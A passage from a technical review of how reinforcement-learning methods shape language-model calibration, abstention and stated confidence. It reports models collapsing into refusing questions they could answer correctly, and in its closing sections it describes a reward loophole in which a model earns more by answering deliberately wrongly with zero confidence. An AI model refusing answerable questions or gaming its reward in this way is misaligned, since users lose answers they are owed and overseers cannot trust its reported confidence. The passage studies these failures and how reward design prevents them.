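Entropy describes how concentrated the probabilities are, but calibration also depends on accuracy. Ma and colleagues tracked both in Qwen3-8B as they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. On 2024 AIME problems, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation fell from 0.077 to 0.032.

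Overconfidence increased even though the model became more accurate. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all token probabilities in a response. A product of 0.88 over a 500-token solution would require a typical token probability of 0.9997, so the reported values may cover only part of the response or average over its tokens. Either way, the increase agrees with the theory.

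This overconfidence can arise even when each problem has one right answer. A model that has learned to solve a mathematics problem should be certain of its answer, but that certainty carries over to new problems that it solves less reliably. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that a small change to a problem can make a right answer wrong while barely changing the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy has the same weakness once a network has memorized its training set.

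Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the correct responses were clearly more probable. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap, so confidence became higher and less informative about correctness. They repeated the training with different entropy bonuses. A negative bonus, which rewards concentration, made the problem worse, and positive bonuses reduced it, especially the larger one. They did not report an ECE, so their results concern overconfidence and ranking more than calibration in the strict sense.

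### The division by the standard deviation in GRPO

GRPO can cause overconfidence even with a reward that favors calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was a strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. They compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

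The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories with different true rates, and a very simple model assigned each category a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The AUROC in the table measures how well the stated probabilities separate the two outcomes.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
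|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly identical for all four methods. In the simulation, GRPO pushed every probability to 0.99 if the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 if it was below.

The cause is that all the responses in a group face the same outcome. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of their rewards when the event happens and $\sigma_0$ when it does not. If the true probability is $p$, the average advantage of stating $q$ is approximately

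$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\ln q+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\ln(1-q)$$

plus a term that does not depend on $q$. The division has put unequal weights on the two outcomes, which multiplies the odds of the optimum by $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$, as with the class weights described earlier.

The weights depend on what the model currently states. If its statements vary only slightly around some value $\bar q$, the slopes of the two logarithms give $\sigma_0/\sigma_1\approx\bar q/(1-\bar q)$, so the optimal odds become

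$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\bar q}{1-\bar q}.$$

With $p=0.8$ and a model that correctly outputs 0.8, the odds are $4\times4=16$, so training favors 0.94. Once the model outputs 0.94, the odds are $4\times16=64$ and training favors 0.985. Each time the model reaches the favored confidence, training favors a higher one, until it reaches 1. The Brier score gives the same ratio of standard deviations, so replacing the log score with it would not help.

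With more than two outcomes, the division may sharpen the probabilities, flatten them or shift them between outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that the division leaves the optimum unchanged only if the rewards have the same standard deviation under every outcome. *AlphaBet* therefore trains its models without the division.

A correctness-only reward still causes overconfidence without the division by the standard deviation. With two possible answers and a +1/0 reward, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$ whichever answer is right, so the division favors neither answer. Full confidence is optimal with or without it. The division does change the speed of training. It multiplies the update by 2 on a question the model gets right half of the time and by about 10 on one it gets right 99% of the time, so training continues to raise confidence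 quickly on questions the model has almost mastered.

### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

*Know When You're Wrong* compares cross-entropy supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each method started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same data from seven tasks. On multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On open questions, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

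| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly gave the best calibration and ranking. The paper's abstract describes GRPO and DPO as degrading confidence, but both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The paper attributes the lower ECE after GRPO to a rise in accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and the model's already excessive confidence. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have occurred before the experiment began.

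The starting model's confidence was near zero on questions it often got wrong and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. After GRPO and DPO, the jump on trivia questions came at an accuracy of about 50%. A reward based only on whether the "Yes" or "No" verdict is correct would favor a jump at that point. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, "Yes" is more likely to be the correct verdict, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving "Yes" all the probability. Confidence that jumps from near 0 to near 1 can have a large standard deviation and still not distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

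The spread of a model's confidence matters to anyone who sets a threshold on it. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the starting model looked up from 25% to only 31%, because few answers had a confidence in between. For the supervised version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised version looked up documents for 58% of the questions and gained 95% of the accuracy that looking up every question would have added.

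### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the answer checker with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was an influential early source on how this affects calibration. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites it among the studies that found models overconfident after this training.

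DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, point out that its loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, not their absolute level. If people prefer the first response to the second with probability $\omega$, the loss is lowest when

$$\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\ln\frac{\pi^0_1}{\pi^0_2}+\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega},$$

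where $\beta$ plays the role of the KL anchor's strength. Suppose the two responses start out equally probable and 60% of people prefer the first. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal odds are $1.5^{10}\approx58$, so the first response gets 98% of the probability that the two share. If everyone prefers the first, the loss has no minimum and the gap keeps growing.

Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five datasets and then applied DPO. ECE fell by 2.3 percentage points on one dataset and rose by up to 1.6 points on the others. When they trained on a different dataset from the five used for testing, ECE rose on four of the five, by up to 5.9 points. Before DPO, the fine-tuned models had an ECE of 22% to 28% on familiar data, so they were already poorly calibrated. Starting from a well-calibrated pretrained model shows the effect of DPO on calibration more clearly.

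Preference training can also affect stated confidence, because the reward model scores the whole response, including any confidence written in it. Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models and added random confidence scores, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same preferred response differed only in their confidence score, one widely used reward model rated the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For rejected responses, it rated the high-confidence copy higher 2,598 times and the low-confidence copy higher 374 times.

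The bias was strong enough to outweigh the quality of the responses. Without confidence scores, the reward model ranked the better response first in 92% of pairs. This fell to 41% when the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias of 1,780 to 1,205 on the preferred responses.

The effect on trained models was less consistent. Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after PPO in two models, on six datasets and with two prompt styles. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons in their table, although they describe PPO as worsening calibration. The training prompts in those runs did not ask for a confidence score, so responses rarely contained one for the reward model to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts did ask for one, ECE rose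 in 15 comparisons, fell in eight and did not change in one. This supports their explanation, although higher accuracy and other changes during training can hide the effect.

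## Penalties for wrong answers when the model may decline to answer

When a model must answer, a penalty for wrong answers leaves its best policy unchanged. If the model may decline, it can avoid the penalty by declining the questions it is likely to get wrong. The usual rule gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. Several groups have used this rule to train language models to say "I don't know". Some of their models make far fewer errors, and others refuse every question.

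### Chow's rule

An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $(1+L)\,p-L$, just as it does when the model must answer. Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a recognition system should reject an input. The threshold is 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.82 for $L=4.5$ and 0.9 for $L=9$. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess.

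Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not move the threshold. A designer can therefore also set the threshold at $t$ by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns $r$, the threshold is $(1+r)/2$.

### One decision instead of a graded confidence

Suppose a model is right with probability 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.9 on the rest. With a penalty of $L=1$, it should answer every question, and 75% of its answers will be right. With $L=4.5$, it should answer only the questions where its probability of being right is 0.9, and 90% of its answers will be right. In both cases, the user learns only that $p$ is above the threshold, so with $L=1$ the user can't tell an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance.

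Decisions to answer or decline are not enough to compute ECE, because they do not include confidence values to compare with accuracy. Accuracy on the answered questions should be at least as high as the threshold and is usually well above it, so 90% accuracy at $L=1$ is not a sign of underconfidence. A better test is to make the model answer the questions it declined and check whether its accuracy on them is below the threshold, although this tests confidence only at the threshold.

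Confidence spread is no more informative. If answering counts as a confidence of 1 and declining as 0, a model that randomly chooses half of the questions to answer has the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5.

Researchers can still read a confidence from the output probabilities of the answers, but the reward does not calibrate it, because once the model has decided to answer, full confidence in the most likely answer still maximizes the expected reward. Declining also changes which answers are included in the calibration bias. If the model above has a confidence of 0.9 on every question, its calibration bias is −0.15 when it answers all of them and 0 when it declines the harder half. A fair comparison between two models therefore requires the same set of questions.

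### The case for penalizing errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods confidently because training and evaluation reward guessing. An expanded version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument starts with pretraining, where some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

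Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual benchmarks discourage it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy (20.6% to 16.0%), even though it answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest.

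They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tested this on four leading models of the time, adding a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

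The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worth adopting, but it does not test whether developers would train more cautious models if benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues also warn against using calibration error to measure false answers, because a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Stating a penalty in the prompt may have little effect on a model that was not trained with one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, even when their error rates were above 10%. Kalai and colleagues found that models declined more often at higher stated thresholds, but they tested different models on a set of obscure factual questions.

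### Training with three outcomes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with GRPO, using rewards of +1 for correct answers, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of −1 for both declining and wrong answers. Another language model graded the answers. The training questions came from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and the table gives averages over CRAG and three other test sets. In some tests, the model also received retrieved documents.

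| Model and test | Right, declining costs 1 | Wrong, declining costs 1 | Declined, declining costs 1 | Right, declining is free | Wrong, declining is free | Declined, declining is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
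| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Free abstention removed far more wrong answers than right ones. For Llama with documents, it cut wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and right answers by 7.8, which raised accuracy among answered questions from 52% to 70%. Wei and colleagues also report that training raised the model's output confidence further, as expected from the linear reward, although fewer of its confident answers were wrong.

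On CRAG with documents, they varied the reward for declining.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for declining because it gave the best score. But their score is accuracy minus error rate, which also counts declining as 0, so a different reward could score best under another scoring rule.

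Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, and Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. They trained a separate model for each penalty. For the puzzles, they used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Task | Penalty $L$ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
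|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0 | 0 | 84% | about 15% | almost none |
| Puzzles | 1 | 0.50 | 77.5% | at most 3% | 19.5% |
| Puzzles | 10 | 0.91 | about 66% | under 1% | 33% |
| Puzzles | 20 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| MATH | 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| MATH | 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the puzzle models declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. A set of models trained with different penalties can give a rough confidence level for each question, since an answer is more likely to be correct if the $L=10$ model answers the question than if only the $L=1$ model does. On MATH, querying the model with the highest $L$ first and moving to a lower $L$ after each refusal gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the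 $L=0$ model gave 91.1%.

The model trained with $L=20$ refused every puzzle. Refusing them all is not optimal if the model can solve some puzzles more than 95% of the time, and the $L=10$ model was over 99% accurate on the puzzles it answered.

### How a model drifts into refusing

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can lead to refusals that the reward does not justify. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model answers a question at all, and let $z$ be the corresponding logit, so that $\pi=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $m=(1+L)p-L$ for the expected reward of answering, the overall expected reward is $\pi m$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $\pi(1-\pi)m$. A KL anchor of strength $b$ pulls $z$ back toward its starting value $z_0$, but its gradient contains the same factor. The total push is

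$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\bigl[\,m-b\,(z-z_0)\,\bigr].$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the model answers 50% of the time, 0.0099 at 1% and 0.0001 at 0.01%. The reward gradient and the anchor therefore shrink together as the answer rate falls.

This is harmful mainly because questions share parameters in a real model. If each question had its own logit, it would settle at $z_0+m/b$, which is on the correct side when the anchor is weak. Suppose instead that the questions share parameters, half of them have $p=0.9$, the other half have $p=0.2$, and $L=4.5$. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, or −1.475 overall. Training therefore lowers the model's shared tendency to answer on all questions, including those worth answering. By the time the model could learn to tell the two halves apart, it hardly ever answers, so the gradient for learning the difference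 is tiny.

If answering earns an average reward of $-D$, the shared logit falls at a rate of about $D\pi$ once the probability of answering, $\pi$, is small. After training time $t$, $\pi\approx1/(Dt)$ and the average reward is about $-1/t$. The training curve therefore looks like steady improvement, with reward rising toward zero, even though the model is answering less and less often.

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the drift toward refusal. If the model starts by answering 88% of questions, refusing them all gives a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.1$. Even at $b=0.05$, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, the penalty for refusing everything is about 0.11, whereas answering 88% of the questions in the example loses 1.30. A KL penalty in the opposite direction would grow without limit as $\pi$ approached zero, but standard training does not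 use it.

The proof needs three conditions:

- Answering everything must lose reward on average, which means that average accuracy is below $L/(1+L)$.
- The decisions on all questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range.
- Declining must be a separate action that the model samples during training.

If any one of these is missing, the collapse does not occur in the class of models they analyze. The model can eventually escape the collapse by learning to separate the questions, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the shared signal must change. The full proof does not cover ordinary transformers, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to answer, so the evidence for the collapse in real language models is experimental.

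### How GRPO replaces the penalty

When a group has only two different outcomes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the size of the penalty, as it does when the model must answer. This becomes a problem when answers are rare. If only one of $G$ sampled responses is an answer, that answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

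The average push toward answering is then proportional to $2p-1$, so the threshold is 0.5. With $L=4.5$, a question with $p=0.7$ should be declined, because answering earns −0.65 on average. But GRPO makes answers to it more likely while they are rare. When answers are common, the designed penalty has some effect again and makes them less likely. The answer rate on such questions therefore settles at a level of order $1/G$, which depends on the group size and not on the penalty for wrong answers.

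### Collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested this account on a mix of trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward. In one set of experiments, they trained only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, the push under GRPO was the same for wrong-answer penalties of 1, 4 and 9, as predicted.

They then trained the whole model with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The first token had to be one of two options, answer or refuse. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

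A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that losses on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. Its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

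These experiments used one model family and a mix of questions chosen to meet the first condition, and they forced the model to choose at its first token. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. To fix the problem, they propose having the model always answer and report its confidence, an approach covered with the rewards in the next section.

### Why some models collapse and others do not

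The best evidence on the first condition comes from Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for declining. Before training, Granite 2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 4B 67.5%.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: declined | Qwen: right | Qwen: declined |
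|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Granite began to refuse most questions as soon as the threshold passed its initial accuracy. Qwen, whose initial accuracy was above every threshold tested, never did. The test set had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Prior training also affects how often a model refuses. Granite refused only 7% of questions when Jha and colleagues first taught it to decline the ones it had got wrong and then used a reward of 0 for declining.

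TruthRL's results on CRAG with documents also fit. The Llama model that almost never declined was right on 60.3% of questions, so answering everything gains reward at $L=1$. Che and colleagues give this as a likely reason for TruthRL's success and add that GRPO cannot distort a penalty that is already 1. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model declined 96.4% of questions and got none right. A strict grader may mark correct answers as wrong because of their wording, which would lower measured accuracy below the threshold.

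But low accuracy does not always lead to collapse. On CRAG without documents, the Qwen model that rarely declined was right only 35.3% of the time. The model trained with free abstention still answered a third of the questions, and 74% of those answers were right. If its training questions were equally hard, it must have learned to distinguish the questions it could answer correctly from the others before its answer rate fell too far.

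The puzzle model trained with $L=10$ nearly collapsed, declining 97% of easy puzzles at around step 80, but it declined only 10% by step 300. It reasoned about each puzzle before deciding, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to decide at the first token. Reasoning first gives the model more information about the question, which could make its decision depend less on a tendency shared across questions. No experiment has isolated the effect of this difference. Training length also matters, because a run that stops while the model is still declining most questions looks like a permanent failure.

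### Abstention rewards that depend on difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary the incentive to decline from one question to the next. They keep rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and calculate $\hat p$, the share of right answers among the sampled responses that attempt the question. After the usual GRPO normalization, they add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each refusal. This term is 1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right.

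They make the adjustment after normalization because changing the reward itself would also change the group's mean reward. On hard questions, a higher reward for declining raises that mean, which weakens the reinforcement of the few right answers. In their test, changing the reward itself lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

The method could help a model that is starting to refuse easy questions. If one of eight responses is a right answer and the other seven are refusals, the advantage of each refusal falls from −0.38 to −1.38. But if all eight are refusals, $\hat p$ is undefined and the method changes nothing, so it cannot help a model that has stopped answering. The method also leaves the threshold at 0.5.

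TIAR's measured gains over the fixed reward are small. It had a higher abstention F1 on 17 of the benchmark's 31 datasets. This score combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its refusals are justified. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for the fixed reward. With only one training run, these differences could be due to chance.

### Training on explicit confidence targets

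A fixed penalty gives each model a single confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a target $t$ in each prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$, so the best policy is to answer only when the probability $p$ of being correct exceeds $t$. An earlier attempt with GRPO produced a model that behaved the same at every target.

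He and colleagues trace that failure to dividing by the standard deviation. This division cancels the penalty in groups with only two outcomes, so only groups with all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and refusals) carry information about the target, and these were rare.

Their method, RLEC, omits the division. That leaves very large penalties at high targets, up to 9 at $t=0.9$, which can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by $(1-t)^b$. The expected reward of answering becomes

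$$(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t),$$

which is still positive exactly when $p>t$. The exponent $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first receives a strong signal about the targets and later trains more stably.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with ordinary correctness rewards, TruthRL's reward or the earlier method. Restoring the division made RLEC's responses to different targets nearly identical, which directly supports the explanation.

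The division cannot be the only obstacle. Mohamadi and colleagues also put the penalty in the prompt, and their model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. They trained their puzzle models using the version of GRPO without the division. If they used it here too, a more likely cause is that large penalties dominated training, since they sampled penalties of up to 10 without rescaling. Including low targets, as RLEC does, may also protect against collapse, because the model is still rewarded for answering.

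RLEC does not guarantee the requested accuracy. Accuracy was only 81% at a target of 0.9. On SimpleQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model could answer few of the questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points. When He and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter version came within 0.1 points of the targets on average.

Varying the target also gives an estimate of confidence spread. The abstention rate at a target of 0.6 estimates the share of questions on which the model's implied confidence is below 0.6, so the rates at ten targets give an approximate distribution of implied confidence. For the larger model, this distribution had a standard deviation of 0.234, compared with 0.213 for a model trained to state its confidence under a proper score. The wider spread did not clearly make the model better at choosing which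 questions to answer. At equal coverage, the two models had similar error rates, with RLEC slightly better on the pooled questions and the other model slightly better when each benchmark counted equally.

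## Rewards for accurately stated confidence

If a model is trained to answer or decline, its choice shows only whether its chance of being right is above a threshold. If it also states its confidence with each answer, the reward can depend on that number. Training can then improve accuracy and calibration together, provided that the model cannot get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

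### The RLCR reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced the best-known reward of this kind, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). RLCR subtracts the Brier score from the usual correctness reward, so a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. At a confidence of 0.9 these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81, and at 0.1 they are 0.19 and −0.01.

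For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only at $c=p$, so for any answer, the model does best by stating a confidence equal to $p$. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Compared with a correctness-only reward, RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on questions that the model gets right less than half the time, and a stronger one on questions it gets right more than half the time. This is because the best attainable reward increases with $p$ at a rate of $2p$ under RLCR, but at a constant rate of 1 under a correctness-only reward. The incentive for confidence spread is modest. If half of the questions have $p=0.6$ and half have $p=0.9$, stating those values earns an average reward of 0.585, while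 stating 0.75 every time earns 0.5625.

### Results with RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports training Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs. The modified version removes one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often has good reason to be unsure. The training used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a step that can cause overconfidence even under a proper score. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence.

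The table compares RLCR with a correctness-only reward. It also includes a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right. Other runs used 15,000 mathematics problems for training.

| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, second model | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness-only | AUROC, second model | AUROC, RLCR |
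|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The second model ranked answers better on familiar mathematics problems, but using it means training and running another large network. RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still high, at above 0.2, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

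Confidence spread also changed. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every answer. The RLCR model's stated confidences covered the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

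### How answering wrongly can earn more

Other combinations of correctness and calibration have a loophole. A model can write an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as gibberish, and be perfectly calibrated by stating a confidence of zero. If the reward is the negative Brier score alone, this response earns 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest attempt with accurately stated confidence $p$ earns $-p(1-p)$ on average.

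Adding a correctness reward closes the loophole only if the calibration term is not too large. Suppose the Brier term counts double, so that a right answer earns $1-2(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-2c^2$. Honest confidence is still optimal for a given answer, and it earns

$$p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On such questions, the model does better by giving up. The next table shows the most that an honest attempt can earn under four rewards. Giving up with zero confidence earns 0 under all of them.

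| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness with doubled Brier term | Correctness with log term | Brier term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

With the log term, giving up is better for any chance below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues give the conditions that rule this out. Let $f(c)$ again be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Their test for honest confidence, described earlier, requires $f'(c)/(c-1)=g'(c)/c$, with a common value that is never positive. To remove the incentive for deliberate errors, a reward must also satisfy

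$$f(0)\ge g(0),$$

where both values are limits as $c$ approaches zero. A right answer with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why this is enough, write the best attainable reward as $E(p)=p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. The condition for honest confidence makes $pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)$ equal to zero, so the derivative of $E$ is $f(p)-g(p)$. It also ensures that $f$ never decreases and $g$ never increases with confidence, so $f(p)-g(p)$ is smallest at $p=0$. If $f(0)\ge g(0)$, a higher chance of being right therefore never lowers the best attainable reward.

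With a Brier term of weight $k$, a right answer earns $1-k$ at zero confidence and a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ can be at most 1. RLCR just meets the condition, since both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. A log term fails at any weight if the confidence $c$ can approach zero, because $\ln c$ then falls without limit. It meets the condition if designers give it a small weight and restrict the confidence. Tan and colleagues use a weight of $1/\ln 202\approx0.19$, which meets the condition for confidences between 1/203 and 202/203.

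### Deliberate errors in practice

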